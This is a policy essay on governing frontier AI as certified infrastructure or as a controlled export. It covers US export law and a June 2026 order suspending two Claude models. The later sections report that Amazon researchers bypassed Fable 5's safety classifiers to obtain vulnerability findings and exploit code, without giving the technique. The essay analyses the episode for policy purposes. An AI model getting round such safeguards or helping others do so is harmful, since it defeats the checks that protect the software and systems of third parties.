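# Whether Frontier AI Will Be Governed as Trusted Infrastructure or as a Controlled Export

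## What it would mean to treat frontier AI as infrastructure or as a controlled export

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers sell access across borders, so a bank in Frankfurt can often use the same model on the same day as a customer in California. Governments have begun to ask on what terms these sales should continue. One option is to treat the models as infrastructure, available to anyone once independent bodies have checked that the models meet published standards. The other is to treat them as a controlled export, which foreigners may use only with a state's permission. The choice became a practical one in June 2026, when the United States put two models from the company Anthropic under export control. It lifted the order 18 days later.

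### Frontier models and how they reach people

RAND, an American research institute, counts a model as frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day, so a model that qualified two years ago may not qualify now. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what export controls mean for countries without their own frontier models, gives Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as examples of frontier models. It leaves out the narrower AI techniques that security products have used for years.

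What a government can control depends heavily on what a model physically consists of. Training is the long computation in which a developer fits a model to enormous amounts of data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which capture what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

A model's weights are numbers stored in files. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At two bytes each, they take up less than six terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, according to a Vox article that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong.

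A model can reach its users by three routes, and what separates them is who ends up with the weights.

The most familiar is hosted access. The model runs on its provider's computers, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet without ever getting the weights. The provider therefore keeps a good deal of control after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists what a host can still do: monitor use, cap it, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards, or retire the model. A government that wants to stop foreign use of a hosted model can therefore ask the provider, which is able to cut off access.

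A developer can also transfer the weights to a customer or to a cloud company. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August 2025 o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that several weapons laboratories share. Amazon does something similar for ordinary customers through Bedrock, a cloud service that offers other companies' models. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, Amazon copies each model into accounts that Amazon runs and the developer cannot enter. A Bedrock customer will hardly notice the difference from hosted access, since the customer does not hold the weights either. But the developer sees much less of what users are doing, and an order to withdraw the model has to bind both companies.

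The most open way to release a model is to post its weights for anyone to download, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, which makes it an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stresses that a company can never reverse this step, though it can open a closed model at any time. The company also can't monitor what people do with their copies. Someone with the skill can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further, and then share the altered version. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models need so much hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune that, at the frontier, this danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The developer's lack of control also appeals to users. A hospital, for example, can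 run an open-weight model on its own premises without sending patient records anywhere, and no foreign government can switch it off.

Some models take none of these routes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of access that begins with systems a company keeps for its own staff. Export law can matter even for these systems, because some staff are foreign nationals.

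### Two forms of governance

People who call frontier AI infrastructure can mean two things. They may mean that a lot else has come to depend on it, as with electricity. Woodward and Rogoyski argue along these lines that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. Or they may mean the institutions that make a technology safe to depend on. *Assuring Intelligence*, Nguyen's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses this second sense. It calls for independent validation, incident reporting and authentication standards like those the United States built for aviation, finance and medicines. The essay covers American AI products in general and says little about which foreigners may use the strongest ones.

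Governing frontier AI as trusted infrastructure requires that many people rely on the models and that a system of assurance makes it reasonable for them to do so. Assurance here means evidence, checked by someone other than the maker, that a system meets stated requirements. A model that meets them is available to whoever wants it. A model that fails is withheld, or released only through a route its developer can still control. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a similar approach to open-weight releases, based on what the developer can demonstrate about safety and how risky the context is.

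An export control is a legal rule that a good, a piece of software or a technology may go to certain countries or persons only with a government licence. States apply such controls to weapons and to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or harmful uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use system. Its regulations require an exporter to establish what the item is, and also where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. According to BIS, an exporter whose transaction falls under any of ten general prohibitions may not proceed without a licence or a licence exception.

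Under trusted infrastructure, officials spend their time examining the model, while under export control they mostly examine the customer. This difference is a quick way to tell the two forms apart, and the table breaks it down into features that an outsider can observe.

| Feature | Trusted infrastructure | Controlled export |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Anyone may use a model that has passed | Foreigners may not use it without a licence or an exemption |
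| Ground of decision | Published criteria that the model must meet | Nationality, destination and end use |
| Who checks | A body independent of the developer, public or private | The exporting government |
| How access ends | The checking body withdraws its approval when the model no longer meets the criteria | The government revokes a licence or imposes a new requirement |
| Appeal | A complaints procedure that the checking body must maintain | Review, if any, by the government that refused |

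Foreign customers have the most reason to care about the fourth row. To withdraw a certificate, a certifier has to identify a requirement the product failed, and the maker can then fix the fault or dispute the finding. With an export order, there may be nothing to fix. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the June 2026 order had no published criteria and that customers in allied countries lost access without warning.

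Few real arrangements fit neatly into one column. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers in any scheme for rationing access, on what published criteria, and what recourse people outside the tiers have. It then compares two ways for a government to examine a model. In the European Union, published articles of the AI Act empower an AI Office to demand information from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to show their strongest models to the government before anyone else, but the threshold that decides which models it covers is secret. The American order requires no licence, so it is not export control. It still fails the second row of the left-hand column, because a foreign buyer cannot find out what would bring a model under the order.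 RUSI has a similar complaint about the label "trusted partner", which governments and developers give to organisations they approve for access that others do not have. Unless the requirements for earning it are published, the label records a political judgement in technical-sounding language.

### Borrowed words: standard, evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

The left-hand column uses a vocabulary that engineers and trade officials developed long before AI. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains part of it using a coffee pot, and the same example can illustrate the rest.

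A standard is a document, approved by consensus at a recognised body, that sets requirements for the pot, such as how much heat its casing must withstand. An evaluation, which engineers would call a test, measures the pot by a fixed procedure and reports the result without judging whether the pot is acceptable. An audit is a systematic, independent examination of records, such as the factory's, to see how far the maker meets its requirements. Certification is a formal statement, from a body independent of the maker and the buyer, that the pot meets the standard. Accreditation confirms that the certifying body or test laboratory is itself competent, impartial and consistent in its operation, under the 2020 international definition reproduced in ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*.

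Carnahan and Phelps warn that their coffee pot could have a genuine certificate and still be dangerous if the standard covered the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. Similarly, a frontier model could be certified after tests that thoroughly covered help with biological weapons but left out hacking. Some of the best-known certificates, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, cover how an organisation runs itself rather than what it makes, so a certified company can still make a dangerous product.

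A weaker instrument is the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which the maker vouches for its own product. Carnahan and Phelps say this generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. A developer's own report on its model's safety is at best a declaration of this kind, and if the model is open-weight, the developer cannot recall it.

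Workplace equipment certification in the United States is a working example of the whole system. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use certified products in 39 categories, including many kinds of electrical equipment. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants*, private laboratories test the equipment against standards that other organisations publish, and authorise the manufacturer to put the laboratory's mark on it. OSHA assesses each laboratory before recognising it, audits it regularly, and requires it to apply for renewal every five years. Each laboratory must be independent of the companies that make, sell and use the equipment, and have a working procedure for complaints and disputes.

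OSHA has no authority over manufacturers of electrical equipment, but it can penalise an employer who uses equipment without the required approval. Manufacturers therefore seek certification because their customers need it. The duties of banks, hospitals and government departments that buy access to AI could give developers a similar reason to seek certification, even if no law required them to. The electrical system does not check the buyer's nationality.

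### Why a country can use both

Nationality still affects certification indirectly. Foreign laboratories may apply to OSHA, but OSHA must then consider how their governments treat American laboratories. The CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European Union rules, does not satisfy OSHA's requirement. Governments can reduce these barriers through mutual recognition, an agreement to accept one another's certificates. Without it, a published standard can keep foreign products out quite effectively.

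Government involvement also doesn't show which form is in place. A separate RAND report, on security at AI companies, describes three ways to check that developers comply. The government could enforce standards on high-risk developers or authorise particular developers for federal use, or an industry consortium could certify its members. Any of these would fit the left-hand column if the criteria are public and meeting them is enough.

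The same object can also be subject to both systems. An American airliner needs a certificate of airworthiness before it carries passengers, and for some destinations it also needs an export licence. Neither can replace the other, because the certificate covers safety and the licence covers where the aircraft may be sent.

A certificate can be a condition of export. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed an international system that would certify countries against minimum standards for advanced AI. States could then restrict exports of specialised hardware and other inputs to countries without the certificate, and a country might have to adopt the same restrictions to earn its own. Their scheme controls inputs rather than finished models, but it could easily be extended to models. A government might license a model for export only after an independent body had certified it, or might waive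 the licence for foreign customers who had passed a security audit.

The two approaches differ mainly on whether a foreign customer should be allowed to use a model that has passed every test. Supporters of trusted infrastructure would allow it, because they think other countries will build on a technology only if they can earn access to it under public rules. Supporters of export control would leave the decision to the state where the model was made, because a model can work as its developer intended and still help a hostile user break into a power grid. Others would combine the two by requiring licences only for the few most dangerous capabilities and making independent assurance the ordinary way to get a licence.

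## How US export law reaches chips, model weights and remote use

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 largely determines whether the United States could require such licences. It lets the executive branch control exports of dual-use items, and BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Act and the EAR clearly cover advanced chips and probably cover model weights, although BIS has never enforced a general rule on weights. It is much less clear that they cover foreigners who use a hosted model remotely, which is how most people use frontier AI.

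### How an exporter finds out whether it needs a licence

An exporter first asks whether its item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it. Nearly everything in the United States is, and so are American-made items anywhere in the world. Foreign-made goods are too if they contain more than a small share of controlled American parts or if a foreign factory made them with certain American technology. This is how BIS can control a chip made in Taiwan. Published software and technology are outside the EAR, so model weights that a developer has posted for anyone to download generally are too.

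An item can be a physical good, software or "technology", which has a narrower meaning here than usual. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the statutory definition as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A blueprint for a missile engine clearly qualifies. The EAR's own definition includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown dates that wording to 1996 or earlier, so it was not written with AI models in mind.

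The exporter then looks for the item on BIS's control list, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number. In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. In 4E091, a former entry for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Each entry gives BIS's reasons for controlling the item, and a chart shows which reasons apply to which countries. If a reason applies to the destination country, the exporter needs a licence unless a published exception covers the sale. Most ordinary goods have no entry of their own and can go to most places without a licence.

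Even an unlisted item can need a licence because of who will receive it or how they will use it. BIS keeps a list of foreign companies and institutions that Americans may not supply without permission, and separately restricts uses such as missile programmes and military intelligence. These rules often depend on what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

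An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer who is a Canadian citizen, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. The rule wouldn't apply if the engineer had a green card, because permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons for this purpose.

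BIS can also impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule, by writing to a single company about a particular item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such an "is-informed" letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation, and that BIS had earlier used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown points to a more open alternative for urgent cases, a holding category numbered 0Y521 for items that BIS has not yet classified. BIS could use it to publish the technical thresholds that concern the government, so that every developer would know whether it met them.

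### From chips to weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with hardware. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule released on 7 October 2022 put controls on advanced computing chips, products containing them and equipment for making semiconductors. The rule also covered supercomputers as an end use. Chips suit export control well because they are made by a few companies and are physical objects that customs officers can inspect.

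A finished model is harder to control at a border, because anyone who copies its weights no longer needs the American company that trained it. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled both chips and weights worldwide. Entry 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Exporters would have needed a licence or an exception to send these weights to any country.

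The rule divided countries into three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies, including Canada, would have had fairly free access, while arms-embargoed countries, including China, would have had almost none. Most countries fell in between, with limits on how many advanced chips each could import. Open-weight models were exempt. BIS also intended to exempt any closed model weaker than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the better model.

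The Diffusion Rule controlled possession of model weights. A company in Brazil could have continued using an American model over the internet without a licence, as long as the weights stayed where they were. The largest American developers could therefore have kept most of their foreign customers, but they would have needed permission to install their best models in many foreign data centres.

BIS never enforced any of the rule. In May 2025, under the Trump administration and after protests from industry and allied governments, it announced that it would drop the rule. BIS did not formally remove it until 19 November 2026, although accounts of the June 2026 dispute often treat it as gone from May 2025, and Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on his return to office. When Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June, the regulations therefore still contained an entry for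 model weights, but the government had promised not to use it, and Commerce relied on other powers in its letter. Since November, the control list has had no entry for model weights.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The document that removed the weights entry also tightened the controls on chips to address a gap left by the 2022 rule. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy the most advanced American chips, even for a subsidiary abroad, but it could rent time on them in someone else's data centre in Malaysia. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), American export controls therefore did not stop foreign data centres from offering this service.

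Members of Congress had been trying to close the gap. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a June bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspicious customers. The administration chose a much stronger measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on publication and allowed public comment afterwards. The rule uses "super intelligence" throughout where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's term.

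The rule's origin was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's drafting and direction to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

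The central provision is a new end-use control on advanced chips for data centres that supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, most importantly China. Anyone who exports the chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into such a data centre. BIS will judge applications case by case.

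Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it nearly 16,000 units, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Running at 40 per cent of its top speed, a cluster that size would need around ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. The threshold is therefore far too low to cover only the training of frontier models. It also covers companies that rent chips to run models for their customers, and BIS lists running advanced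 models among its concerns.

Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading work across sites, because it applies across "linked data centres", which are facilities networked to share their workload as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

The control also applies after a chip is sold. If a Norwegian operator buys a thousand H100s for European customers and later rents them all to a Chinese company, it now needs an American licence even though the chips have not moved, because the EAR treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. Operators that were already supplying significant computing power to such companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's assertions about the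 legality of earlier deployments as contestable.

Chip exporters, foundries and data centres must investigate their customers, including anyone who indirectly owns or controls them. Commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt. BIS does not consider them a comparable threat.

Under a separate part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. Companies with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore on easier terms than a Singaporean competitor. BIS also warns governments that tolerate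 evasion to expect consequences, such as import restrictions or a lower standing in the American export control system.

The rule controls hardware, and whether the hardware needs a licence depends on what a data centre does for its remote customers. The rule has no classification for models and requires no licence to use one. The test is based on companies rather than individuals. A Chinese company's Irish subsidiary counts as Chinese, but a Chinese citizen working for a French bank does not. Because the rule applies only when there is an export or a transfer abroad, it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

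This route let the administration restrict remote use without claiming that remote use is an export. Shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export, and BIS has long set conditions on how the buyer uses the chip. The June letter had gone further by treating access to a hosted model as something the Commerce Department could license directly.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

For years BIS consistently held that a company does not export a program by running it on an American server and letting foreigners use it, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. This applies only if the foreigners cannot download the program and the company does not give them code, a licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has relied on three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that all three were still on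 BIS's website after the June letter. BIS can change its position, because an advisory opinion is only a reply to a particular enquirer. But a company that has built its business on these opinions could fairly object if BIS made the change in a confidential letter to someone else.

Export law can cover things without physical form. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) sets out the government's case that controls have always reached intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, likewise reads the 2018 Act as authorising controls on commercial AI. Both points help to show that a model can be a controlled item, but not that a user who asks it a question has received that item.

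Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control, and the government's legal position is different for each. The first is the weights, which fit the law best because they are the technology itself. However, the weights of a hosted model never leave the provider's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users.

The government might instead control particular outputs. If a model wrote instructions for building a controlled cyber weapon, those instructions could themselves be "technology", and sending them to a reader in another country would be an export, much as emailing a blueprint would be. This would fit the existing meaning of "release", because the user receives the answer. This seems to me the most promising theory for reaching remote users, but it covers only the dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable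 an Export?*, an essay on the June order, objects that the letter named the models but not the controlled items their outputs would help anyone make. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all foreign use under this theory, the government would have to show that the developer's filters can't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

The broadest possibility is that any access counts. On this point, the Harvard essay looks at what BIS has meant by "release". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a foreigner's theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model sees only an answer, not the weights, design or source code.

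According to the essay, the government will probably cite distillation in reply. A rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, capturing some of the original's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. If access lets a competitor reconstruct much of what the developer built, the government can argue that access amounts to release.

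But the EAR already deal with a similar danger in ordinary software, and they don't treat it as a release. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. According to the essay, it is hard to see why laborious extraction should count as a release for a model when it doesn't for a program. I find this persuasive as a reading of the current text, but weaker as an argument about what the law should be, since a distilled copy of a frontier model could be much more dangerous than a reconstructed accounting program.

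The government also has a practical argument for controlling remote access. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that a hosted model keeps the technology in one place while making the capability available worldwide. A law that covers the weights but not access may therefore miss most of what officials fear, because a hostile agency looking for flaws in a power company's software needs the model's answers and has little use for its weights. This is a good reason for Congress to change the statute, but it does little to show that the statute already covers remote access.

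The essay considers one other legal argument for each side, and neither seems decisive. Economic sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, which shows that American law can control remote access. But the Treasury runs those sanctions under a different statute, which covers "transactions" as well as exports and has its own exemption for informational materials. On the other side, Anthropic might claim the EAR's exclusion for widely disseminated software, but that would be awkward because the company keeps its model's weights secret, however many people use the model.

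The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 Act so that BIS could control remote access as well as exports. Remote access would include a foreign person's use of an item under American jurisdiction through a network connection, according to an official summary reproduced in CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate sent it to its Banking Committee, where it has stayed, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In early December, Senator Jim Banks said that the Senate's annual defence bill contained export control measures from several colleagues, including Dave McCormick, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). McCormick sponsors the Senate version of the remote access bill, but Banks did not name that bill.

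Opponents of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access, which leaves room for an implied power. Legislators also sometimes pass laws to confirm powers they think an agency already has. Still, the vote, the older opinions and the 2016 rule together make the broad reading look doubtful. One of Anthropic's customers put this question to a federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026, in a lawsuit claiming that the order exceeded the government's authority.

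Even if the bill became law, BIS would still have to decide which models to control, and for which users, before anyone needed a licence to use one. Its control list has had no entry written for model weights since November.

### One model, used in Toronto and in California

Suppose an American company trains a closed model and keeps it on servers in Virginia. A Canadian accountant in Toronto pays for a subscription and asks the model about tax law. Under the older BIS opinions, the company has exported nothing. If the government controls certain outputs, the tax answers still need no licence, though a reply containing controlled weapons technology might. The subscription itself could need a licence only if all access counts as an export. BIS requires few licences for Canada, but it can impose further requirements through an is-informed letter, and the June letter required a licence for foreigners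 of every nationality.

Suppose the company hires another Canadian, an engineer, to work in California. If she only types prompts, as the accountant does, the legal question is the same, except that the government must rely on the deemed-export rule because nothing crosses a border. If her job lets her open and copy the weights, she has probably received the technology itself, and the company has made a deemed export to Canada. With 4E091 gone, the company would ordinarily need a licence for that only if another entry covered the weights, or if an end-use rule or a letter from BIS applied. The deemed-export rule would not apply to her if she had a green card.

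Finally, the company copies the weights to a customer's server in Toronto. This is clearly an export, because a complete working model has left the country. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Canadian customer would probably have qualified for the exception for close allies. Today the company would ordinarily need no licence, for the same reasons as in the engineer's case. If the customer later sent the weights to Shanghai, that would be a re-export, and the rules for China would apply. If the company had instead published the weights for anyone to download, the EAR would generally not cover them in any of these cases.

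The November rule also applies to the chips in the Toronto server. If the data centre's owner rented enough of them to a Chinese company, the owner would need an American licence, even if that company used them only to run a Chinese model.

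## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

The Commerce Department's first known order restricting a particular frontier model lasted from 12 June to 30 June 2026. It covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The order restricted only foreigners, but it led to every customer losing access, including Americans. Anthropic and the administration disagree about how that happened, and much of each side's account became public through anonymous sources.

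### One model in two versions

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model when a request looks like hacking.

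Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, while Fable 5 offered attackers nothing unique. The claim about Fable 5 depended on its safeguards, because someone who fully bypassed them would in effect be using Mythos 5.

Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. In April, Anthropic had given an earlier version to 12 American companies and then to about 40 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the administration approved a further list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the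 government asked. SK Telecom, which other reports named as the company, said there was no basis for linking it with China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The NSA may have had a more direct reason for alarm. TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* relays a report in The Economist about remarks Senator Mark Warner made on 11 June. Warner said the NSA's head had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. This account is third-hand, but if officials believed anything like it, they had good reason to worry about a public version of the same model.

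### From a test at Amazon to the Commerce letter

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells its models to other companies. In the days after the release, Amazon researchers found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that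 evening and the next morning.

Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details beyond a "national security threat". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official, who told Politico that the administration used export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with the company had failed.

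The two sides also dispute whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was reachable. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official says the company claimed he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

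The two sides' accounts of the release also differ. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government approved the launch, while Axios' source close to the company said only that officials had notice of it and did not object. Fox Business' sources say the government had made clear that the launch would be the first test of a new executive order on frontier models. If the administration thought it had set expectations and Anthropic thought it had met them, each would have found the other's behaviour on Friday hard to understand.

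The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From then on, the company needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Mayer Brown sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used this power before, according to an export control expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The second is a provision of the EAR that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item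 will reach a military-intelligence user in a country such as China or Russia.

The letter named that risk but gave no evidence for it. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Bloomberg saw a copy and found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to use these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. As the previous section explained, it was already doubtful whether using a hosted model is an export at all.

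### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect immediately, but Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities and said it had no reliable way to check them in real time. Under the deemed-export rule, the restriction applied to a French citizen in Chicago as much as to one in Paris. Anthropic's foreign staff also lost access, and Froman notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that some of them had built and maintained the models.

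Checking passports at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies build models into sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents that send requests automatically. A foreign employee could therefore be using Fable 5 without an account, perhaps unknowingly.

The order was poorly suited to the problem that prompted it, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy, and the letter left Americans legally free to use both models. Officials had first asked Anthropic to take the models down altogether, which would have stopped anyone from using the jailbreak. Export law gave them power only over foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so the order still led it to take the models down for everyone.

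This mismatch is one reason observers have looked for other motives. In February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Froman reports that some people see the June order as an escalation of that quarrel, while others attribute it to the Korean company's access or to the jailbreak. He doubts anyone will ever know which was decisive. All three could have contributed. The letter's language about diversion to foreign military intelligence fits the Korean episode better than it fits Amazon's report.

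### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's main argument was that Amazon's researchers could have got everything they got from Fable 5 elsewhere. It tried the report's tasks on weaker models and found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. For the one flaw that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit, Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

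Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found the flaws by asking what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June that supported Anthropic's position and asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

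Officials thought the bypass had unlocked dangerous abilities. Fox Business describes it in much stronger terms than Anthropic does, as a workaround by Amazon and five other companies that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. If that is accurate, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't address the officials' concern, because a trick that gets a model to do an easy forbidden task may also get it to do a hard one. Repeating the easy task on Haiku 4.5 can't rule this out.

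Anthropic says Amazon's technique unblocked only requests within a safety margin. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure lets through something harmless, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic also says nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unblock a whole range of harmful behaviour. The most direct check would be to try Amazon's technique on a task that only Mythos can do, but Anthropic's post does not describe such a test. The post therefore gives good evidence of what the researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what they might have obtained with more time.

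The government had a case for acting even if the particular flaws were minor. Officials knew that the public was using the same model as Mythos with classifiers in front of it, and that outsiders had got past the classifiers within days. They could not know by Friday afternoon how extensive the vulnerability was. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic first dismissed the problem as isolated, when a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. An administration official said that only Anthropic received an order because other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause while someone investigates, but a much weaker one for 18 days of worldwide licensing or for withholding the details from the company that had to fix the fault.

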